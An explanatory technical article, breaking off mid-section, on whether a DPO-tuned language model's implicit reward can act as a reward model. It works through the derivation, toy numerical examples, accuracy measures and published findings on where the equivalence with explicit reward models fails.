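# Can a model fine-tuned with DPO serve as a reward model?

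## What a reward model does and what DPO trains

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a reward model, which scores each response, and then trains a language model to write responses that score highly. DPO does not train a separate reward model. The paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" because anyone can calculate a score for any response from the probabilities that the tuned model and the model it started from assign to it.

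That score isn't necessarily good. Rafailov and colleagues mostly judged their DPO models by the text the models wrote, but a reward model has to rank responses that people or other models may have written, on prompts it has never seen.

Reward models are also useful outside RLHF's training loop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes best-of-n sampling, where a system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, and rejection sampling, which then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses, usually chosen from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. If a DPO model can serve as a reward model, a team that has already run DPO would get a scorer for both methods without another training run. Many teams have already run DPO or a variant, and Lambert's examples of the resulting models include Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

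Some researchers already rely on the score. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the difference between two responses' scores to choose preference data for training. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) is about breaking the score into rewards for the separate steps of a response, which can guide reinforcement learning without the expense of labelling every step. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO model could label its own responses to new prompts and learn from those labels.

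If the score is poor, all of these schemes go wrong in the same way. They label the worse response "better", and the next round of training pushes the model towards it. On the benchmark in *RMGAP* (2026), the DPO-trained Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. It would therefore mislabel about 45 in every 100 pairs like these. Skywork-Reward-V2, a purpose-built reward model from the same Llama 3.1 8B family, got 68.0%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether DPO caused the gap, but it does show that a DPO model used as a reward model without further training can be less accurate than a purpose-built one.

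### Preference pairs and explicit reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A language model viewed as something that generates responses with certain probabilities is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *reference model* is the model from which preference training starts, normally one already fine-tuned on example answers. Practitioners keep a frozen copy of it for comparison.

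The training data are *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. People label the pairs, though now another language model often does.

To get from such labels to numerical scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference in reward:

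$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward of 2 means nothing on its own. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average over all pairs of

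$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards, 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and 3.05 when it is 3 lower.

The loss doesn't specify what kind of function $r$ should be. In an *explicit reward model*, $r$ is a language model with a different final layer. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation, and its final layer (the unembedding layer) converts that list into probabilities for the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes replacing this layer with one that outputs a single number. That number is the reward, $\langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$, which is computed by multiplying each entry of the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$ by the matching entry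 in a learned list of weights $u$ and adding up the results. The representation usually comes from the last token, since that is the only position where the network has processed the prompt and the entire response.

### From RLHF to DPO

RLHF uses preference pairs in two stages. First it trains an explicit reward model on them with the loss above. Then it sets the policy to work on a batch of prompts, has the reward model score what comes out, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this second stage, according to Lambert. The quantity to maximise is

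$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the expectation runs over responses that the policy writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the policy can wander off to strange responses that the reward model never met in training, where its scores are least trustworthy.

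The second stage is unstable and takes a lot of compute, since it needs several large models in memory and new text from the policy throughout. But the process ends with both a tuned policy and a reward model that can score other text.

DPO collapses the stages into one. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no reward model and no sampling, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

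Compare this with the reward model's loss. It is the same formula, except that a particular expression now stands where the reward stood:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the *implicit reward*, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the RLHF objective by finding the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. It is positive for responses that tuning has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero.

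Each DPO training step raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. It gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly than to pairs it already ranks correctly. In this sense, DPO fits a reward model to the data, with the reward computed from the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's.

The default beta in the DPO paper is 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation). At 0.1, a response gains one unit of implicit reward when its probability rises by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. For a response of 200 tokens, this means making each token only about 5% more probable.

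*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) points out that both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward from the network. That difference seems unlikely to matter much, so a gap in reliability between them needs explaining.

### Computing the two scores

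An explicit reward model scores a response in one forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network. It takes the prompt and response as input and outputs a single number at the last token.

Computing the implicit reward requires two language models, the tuned policy and the reference model. Each model processes the prompt and response, and its log-probabilities are summed over the response tokens only. The reward is the policy's sum minus the reference model's sum, with the difference multiplied by beta. The score for a 500-token response therefore combines 500 comparisons between the two models, one per token, whereas an explicit reward model scores the whole response once.

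The formula in *RMGAP* omits beta. This doesn't affect ranking, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. It would matter if the score were used as a reward in further training, where the size of the score also matters. The derivation also produces an extra term that depends only on the prompt. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, notes that this term cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. Comparing scores across prompts is riskier because the term can differ between them.

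The implicit reward model needs no separate training, but scoring a response with it takes roughly twice as much compute as with an explicit reward model of the same size, because both the DPO model and the reference model have to process the response. For DPO training, Lambert recommends computing the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and storing them. This isn't possible in best-of-n sampling, because the responses are generated just before they are scored.

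Ordinary DPO training calculates these scores only for logging. The standard code, which Lambert reproduces, does this in two lines at the end, with a comment stating that purpose.

### Reward accuracy and likelihood ranking accuracy

Reward models are usually tested by their *reward accuracy*, the share of preference pairs not used in training for which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, use this measure for both explicit and DPO-trained models in their benchmark, RewardBench. Random guessing gets 50%, and Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success.

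A DPO-trained model invites another question, which is whether it is more likely to *write* the chosen response than the rejected one. The share of pairs for which it is, going by the policy's probabilities alone, is the *likelihood ranking accuracy*. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call it simply "ranking accuracy" and warn that it is not the same thing as reward accuracy. The two can disagree about the same model and the same pair, as in this made-up example with beta at 0.1:

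| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the tuned policy | −52 | −48 |
| Change | +8 | +2 |
| Implicit reward | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The chosen response has the higher implicit reward, so this pair counts as a success for reward accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.6 difference in implicit reward means a 65% chance that the chosen response is better. But the policy's log-probability is higher by 4 for the rejected response, so the policy is $e^4$, or about 55, times more likely to produce that response than the chosen one. The pair therefore counts as a failure for likelihood ranking accuracy.

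These results are consistent. The reference model was $e^{10}$, about 22,000, times more likely to write the rejected response, and tuning cut that ratio to 55. The implicit reward measures how far and in which direction the policy moved, but what the policy will write depends on where it ended up. Chen and colleagues separate the two algebraically by splitting the chosen response's lead in implicit reward into a part from the policy and a part from the reference model. Here the policy contributes 0.1 × (−52 + 48) = −0.4 and the reference model contributes 0.1 × (−50 + 60) = +1.0, so the lead is positive only because the reference model favored the rejected response so strongly.

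Conversely, a policy can be more likely to write the chosen response but still rank the pair incorrectly as a reward model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −60, and tuning changes these to −52 and −56. The policy is still 55 times likelier to write the chosen response, but with β = 0.1 its implicit rewards are −0.2 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one.

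Chen and colleagues consider the likelihood measure, on which tuned models tend to do badly, more important in practice because users sample from the policy and not from a ratio of two models. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but someone scoring existing responses never samples from the policy, so reward accuracy is the relevant measure for that purpose. DPO training runs also normally display reward accuracy. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, defines the logged "rewards/accuracies" as how often the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's. A policy can do well on this measure and still be more likely to write the rejected response in most pairs.

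Reward accuracy can also turn into likelihood ranking accuracy by accident. Developers sometimes release a DPO-trained model without saying which reference model they used, or without releasing it. *Reward Auditor* explains that the convention in that case is to set the reference probability to 1 for every response, which leaves only the policy's log-probability as the score. In the table's example, the scores would be −5.2 for the chosen response and −4.8 for the rejected one, so a pair that the implicit reward ranks correctly would count as an error.

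## How a reward is derived from a DPO policy

The division by the reference model's probability comes from the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues solved that objective for the best possible policy, then rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The algebra is short and can be checked on a calculator using a toy case with three possible responses.

### The best policy for a known reward

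Suppose someone already knows the reward $r(x,y)$ of every response. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is then

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where the second term, summed over responses, is the KL penalty written out. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing $r/\beta$ as the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$ puts everything under one logarithm:

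$$\min_\pi \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1, but they add up to

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which is known as the normalising term or partition function. Dividing each denominator by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution,

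$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The choice of $\pi$ has no effect on $Z(x)$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive for any other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. To get the best policy, then, one multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to reinforcement learning papers going back at least to 2007.

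Now take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set beta to 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimal probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Log of optimal ÷ reference | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

The third row adds up to $Z(x) = 2.793$, and dividing it by $Z(x)$ gives the fourth row. C has the highest reward, but the optimal policy writes it only about half the time because of the KL penalty. A policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, or 0.39. That is worse than the reference model, which averages 0.7 with no penalty. The optimal policy gets 1.027 after the penalty, which equals $\beta \log Z(x)$.

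### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Consistent with this, each log-ratio in the last row of the table is the reward minus 1.027. The two sets of probabilities are therefore enough to recover the rewards, apart from that constant.

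For a real language model nobody can compute the constant. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ responses of just ten tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

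In the example, C leads A by 2 whether one subtracts the rewards or the log-ratios, so the predicted chance that C is preferred to A is 88%.

In practice, the reward is unknown and only labelled pairs are available. DPO therefore replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the difference above. Substituting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss.

The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* to train models on groups of programs, where one program ranks above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more.

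### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12, which differ from them only by $f(x) = 10$. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because $f(x)$ cancels in every comparison. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every entry in the table's third row by the same factor, and the rescaling removes that factor.

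The paper's main theorem has two conditions: the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, and beta is positive. Under them, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that has the form

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof is the inversion above. Take any reward in the class and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$. This depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and it is the log-ratio of the optimal policy times beta.

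An appendix shows that each class has only one such member. If the implicit rewards of two policies differed by $f(x)$, one policy's probabilities would be the other's multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the multiplier must be 1 and the policies are the same. In the example, the one member with the right form assigns rewards of −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore doesn't restrict which Bradley-Terry preferences it can express. For any explicit reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward gives the same preferences.

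Equivalent rewards must agree on more than which response is better. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 put A, B and C in the same order as 0, 1 and 2, but they imply that C beats A 98% of the time instead of 88%. They also have a different optimal policy, with probabilities of 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying the reward by a number has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing beta by that number. Two reward models with identical reward accuracy can therefore train quite different policies.

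### Why scores are comparable only within a prompt

The implicit reward leaves out $\beta \log Z(x)$, a term that varies by prompt. This term is large when the reference model already tends to write good responses to the prompt and small when it doesn't. The implicit reward therefore measures how good a response is relative to the reference model's typical responses to the same prompt.

This can reverse a comparison between responses to different prompts. Suppose two more prompts each have three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2. On the easy prompt, the reference model usually gives the best response, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and $\log Z(x)$ is 1.84. On the hard prompt, it usually gives the worst, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and $\log Z(x)$ is 0.34. With beta at 1 and optimal policies, the best response to the easy prompt has an implicit reward of 0.16, while the mediocre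 response to the hard prompt has 0.66. A filter that keeps only responses scoring above 0.5 would keep the mediocre response and discard the best one.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because all its candidates answer the same prompt. *GIFT* (Wang, 2025) proposes a training method that avoids it in the same way. The method samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average implicit reward from each response's implicit reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes $Z(x)$, and the division removes beta.

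An explicit reward model's scores are not necessarily easier to compare across prompts, because preference pairs alone don't determine the level of those scores for each prompt either.

### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

What happens if someone runs RLHF with a DPO policy's implicit reward as the reward model? Putting $\hat r$ into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

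These probabilities already add up to 1, so the optimum is the DPO policy itself, as Yamashita and colleagues also note. With the same reference model and the same beta, the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero for the DPO policy and negative for every other one. A perfect optimiser that started from the reference model would therefore only recover the DPO policy, and one that started from the DPO policy would leave it unchanged.

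The same reward yields a different policy only if the set-up changes. In the example, halving beta moves the optimum to 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. Keeping beta at 1 and using the tuned policy as the new reference model gives the same numbers. Best-of-n sampling also changes the output, since it picks the highest-scoring response and applies no KL penalty. All three methods push the output further in the direction DPO training has already taken, without adding information about which responses are good. This helps if the implicit reward is right about the responses in question and does harm if it is wrong.

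This argument does not require $\pi_\theta to be a good policy, or even a DPO policy, so the fact that $\pi_\theta$ is optimal for its implicit reward is not evidence that the reward is good. For example, if all the chosen and rejected labels were swapped before DPO training, the resulting policy would still be optimal for its own implicit reward, but that reward would favour the worse responses.

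### Rewards for single tokens

The implicit reward is a sum over the response's tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. It is tempting to treat each term as a reward for that token. The derivation so far doesn't justify this, because it treats the whole response as a single choice.

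Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave a derivation that treats every token as a separate decision. The *state* $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and adding a token $a$ leads to one definite new state $s'$. The value $V^*(s)$ is the most that the policy can expect from that state onwards, counting future rewards and subtracting future KL penalties. For the optimal policy,

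$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

In reinforcement learning, the right-hand side is called the *advantage* of the token, which is how much the token improves on the value just before it. If the reward comes only at the end of the response, $r(s,a)$ is zero for every earlier token, so each earlier token's score is the change in value.

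In the example, suppose that A is a single token and that B and C share a first token, T. The reference model writes T half the time, and then finishes with B's ending 60% of the time and C's ending 40% of the time. The value before the first token is $\beta \log Z(x) = 1.027$. After T, it rises to $\log(0.6e + 0.4e^2) = 1.523$ because A, the worst response, is no longer possible. T scores the difference, 1.523 − 1.027 = 0.496. C's ending scores 2 − 1.523 = 0.477, and B's ending scores 1 − 1.523 = −0.523. The totals are 0.973 for C and −0.027 for B, as in the table.

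The running total thus gives a score for an unfinished response. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved what this score is for any pair of language models, whatever loss was behind their training. It equals

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\hat r/\beta)\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the ways the reference model might finish the response, and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of the finished text. This always lies between the average final reward and the highest one. For T, the average is 0.373, the score is 0.496 and the maximum is 0.973. So the log-ratio gives the value of a partial response without anyone having to sample endings. But what it averages is the *implicit* reward of those endings. If the model misjudges finished responses, it will misjudge unfinished ones too.

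*From r to Q* gives limited evidence that the token scores identify real mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The token scores changed mostly at the altered words. The paper shows a few such examples and describes the finding as qualitative.

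A DPO model can rank complete responses correctly and still credit the wrong steps, because real training data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* points out that many ways of dividing a total reward among the tokens fit such data equally well. Knowing the correct total for every possible response would determine the token scores, since only one policy fits all those totals. The derivation also requires each token to lead to one definite next state. This fails for agents, whose next state depends on what a website or program sends back, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the log-ratio then no longer recovers the exact reward.

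In text that the tuned policy writes, the per-token log-ratio is positive on average, so the sum tends to grow with the length of the response. Wang notes that this favours long responses and tried dividing the sum by the number of tokens. This makes responses of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is no longer equivalent to the original reward, because length varies between responses to the same prompt. In Wang's experiments on maths problems, the plain sum worked better.

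### What the theorem guarantees

For any reward function, and any reference model and beta that meet the two conditions, exactly one policy has an implicit reward that differs from that reward function by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That policy is also the best one for that reward under the RLHF objective. The theorem guarantees that the policy exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it or that DPO training will find it from a limited set of pairs. It also doesn't establish how accurately a trained model ranks responses it hasn't seen.

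The example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the training data compare only A and C, with C winning 88% of the time, and B never appears. Both of these policies fit the data perfectly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy 1, probability | 0.228 | 0.100 | 0.672 |
| Policy 1, implicit reward | −0.79 | −1.10 | 1.21 |
| Policy 2, probability | 0.101 | 0.600 | 0.299 |
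| Policy 2, implicit reward | −1.60 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

C leads A by 2 in both cases, so the DPO loss is identical. But Policy 1 ranks B last and Policy 2 ranks it first, when it belongs in the middle. An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons could also misrank B, since the data don't constrain its score for B either. In both kinds of model, B's rank depends on how the network generalises from A and C.

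Rafailov and colleagues left open how well a DPO policy generalises to new data compared with one that learns from an explicit reward function. They tested this once, by having policies trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy trained with RLHF. The test didn't measure how well the implicit reward ranked summaries.

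## Where the mathematical equivalence fails

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning without "loss of generality". But the trained policy's implicit reward matches the true reward only if four conditions hold. People's preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, with some real disagreement in the labels. The data must cover the responses that the model will later score. The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must find it. Explicit reward models depend on much the same conditions, so for each one it matters whether a violation hurts the implicit reward more than an explicit one.

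### Labels that never disagree

Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite reward lead produces a 100% preference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if everyone prefers one response to another, DPO's optimal policy therefore never generates the losing response. This is true for any beta, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

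A small sample of preference labels is often unanimous, even though people rarely all prefer the same response. Suppose 80% of people prefer $y$ to $y'$. A dataset with one label for this pair records a 100% preference, and has a one in five chance of favouring $y'$. Even with three labels, there is a 52% chance that all three agree. When a pair's labels all agree, its loss keeps falling as the lead in implicit reward widens, and never reaches zero. With beta at 0.1, going from a lead of 3 to a lead of 10 multiplies the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by $e^{70}$, or about $10^{30}$.

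An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss, which also pushes the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses towards infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue, from observed practice rather than a proof, that RLHF works better here because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits. The reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can balance them. DPO has no second stage and lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

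If each pair has a single label, DPO training pushes the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards toward infinity, whether the true preference is 55% or 99%. This makes the size of the gap a less reliable measure of preference strength, though it doesn't reverse the order of correctly labelled pairs. Training also fits wrong labels as strongly as correct ones.

The paper's alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss:

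$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Multiplying the terms inside the bracket by beta shows that IPO sets a target lead of 0.5 in implicit reward for each labelled pair. Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. If a pair has many labels that split 80–20, the best lead for that pair, considered alone, is 0.3. With only one label, the target is 0.5 however strong the true preference is. IPO therefore keeps the lead from growing without limit, but it can't recover how strong the preference is from a single label.

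If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can fit all three preferences, whether it is implicit in a DPO model or trained separately. Collecting more labels doesn't change this.

### Responses outside the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, showed how badly policies that fit the same comparisons can disagree about an unseen response. Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference model never writes. With beta at 1 and some illustrative numbers, it looks like this:

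| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimal probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A possible DPO policy | 0.543 | 0.362 | 0.095 |
| Its implicit reward | 0.08 | −0.32 | infinite |

D scores 0.41 higher than E under both the optimal policy and the DPO policy, so the two policies have the same DPO loss. But the DPO policy has moved 9.5% of its probability to F, which gets an infinite score because the reference model gives it zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so F's score would be finite. Even so, if the reference model wrote F one time in a million, F would score 11.5, still far above D.

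Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee unless the reference model covers everything that any policy in the class might write. RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The requirements differ because they assume that the explicit reward model's output has an upper limit, which keeps the KL divergence of the resulting policy below a fixed bound. They acknowledge that their counterexample to DPO would also apply to RLHF if the reward were unbounded, but they consider the limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

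These guarantees apply to policies. Someone scoring responses with the implicit reward can clip it too, but clipping every score at 1 would still leave F in first place. A bounded explicit reward model could also rank F first. The theorem limits how far errors in an explicit reward model can distort a policy, but it doesn't show that such a model ranks unseen responses better than the implicit reward does.

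Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss, measured on text the policy generates. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. So at least some of ordinary DPO's drift from the reference model did not improve the summaries.

### When chosen responses become less likely

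The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO both keep the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but don't keep either probability near its starting value. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −50, and training lowers the chosen one to −60 and the rejected one to −80. With beta at 0.1, their implicit rewards are −1 and −3. These rewards rank the pair correctly by a margin of 2, but the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response.

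Some other responses must have gained the lost probability, so their implicit rewards are now positive and the scorer ranks them above the chosen response. That ranking may well be correct, since the chosen response was only preferred to one alternative.

Song and colleagues give an example in which this has a good result. Three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compare only the first two. (The printed example has the reward weights the other way round, which would make the unseen response the worst.) The model describes each response by two features, and the middle response's features are halfway between those of the other two. A model that learns to score the middle response 4.5 above the worst must therefore score the unseen response another 4.5 higher. With equal reference probabilities and beta at 1, the optimal policy produces the unseen response 98.9% of the time,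 and the probability of the chosen middle response falls from 33% to 1%. The implicit reward ranks all three correctly, and an explicit reward model with the same features would too.

In a follow-up simulation without the shared features, the training pairs covered only half of 500 unrelated responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though nothing in the data indicated whether those responses were good.

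The features that a language model shares across responses can generalize a preference to the wrong responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train three models on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, where the chosen and rejected responses were one token each. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. An implicit reward computed at that point would rank "No" above "Never", consistent with the preference label, but it would rank "Yes" above both.

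With one pair and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, a huge number of policies can achieve the same low loss. Which of them training reaches depends on the vectors that the unembedding layer assigns to the tokens. A training step shifts the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and the tokens that gain most are those whose own vectors point the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that each vector has two entries, one for disagreement and one for emphasis:

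- "No" is (1, 0) and "Never" is (1, 1), so the difference is (0, −1). Disagreement has cancelled out.
- "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). Its product with the difference is 0.5, compared with 0 for "No" and −1 for "Never".

"Yes" therefore gains on "No". Training has learned "less emphatic" from the pair, and "Yes" happens to be less emphatic.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden representations of the two responses in a pair. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell further when the pairs in a set were more similar by this score, and rose when the pairs were least similar.

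In the same paper, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. On any prompt where refusals lost probability overall, the implicit reward must score some compliant response above some refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. The experiments didn't include explicit reward models, so they don't show whether one would have had the same problem.

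### When the policy class is too small

More data can't help if no setting of the network's weights gives the right rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse this case with unlimited, correctly generated preference data and perfect optimisation. They show that minimising the DPO loss is the same as choosing, from all the implicit rewards that the network can express, the one that minimises

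$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(P^*(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\hat r}(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\Big)$$

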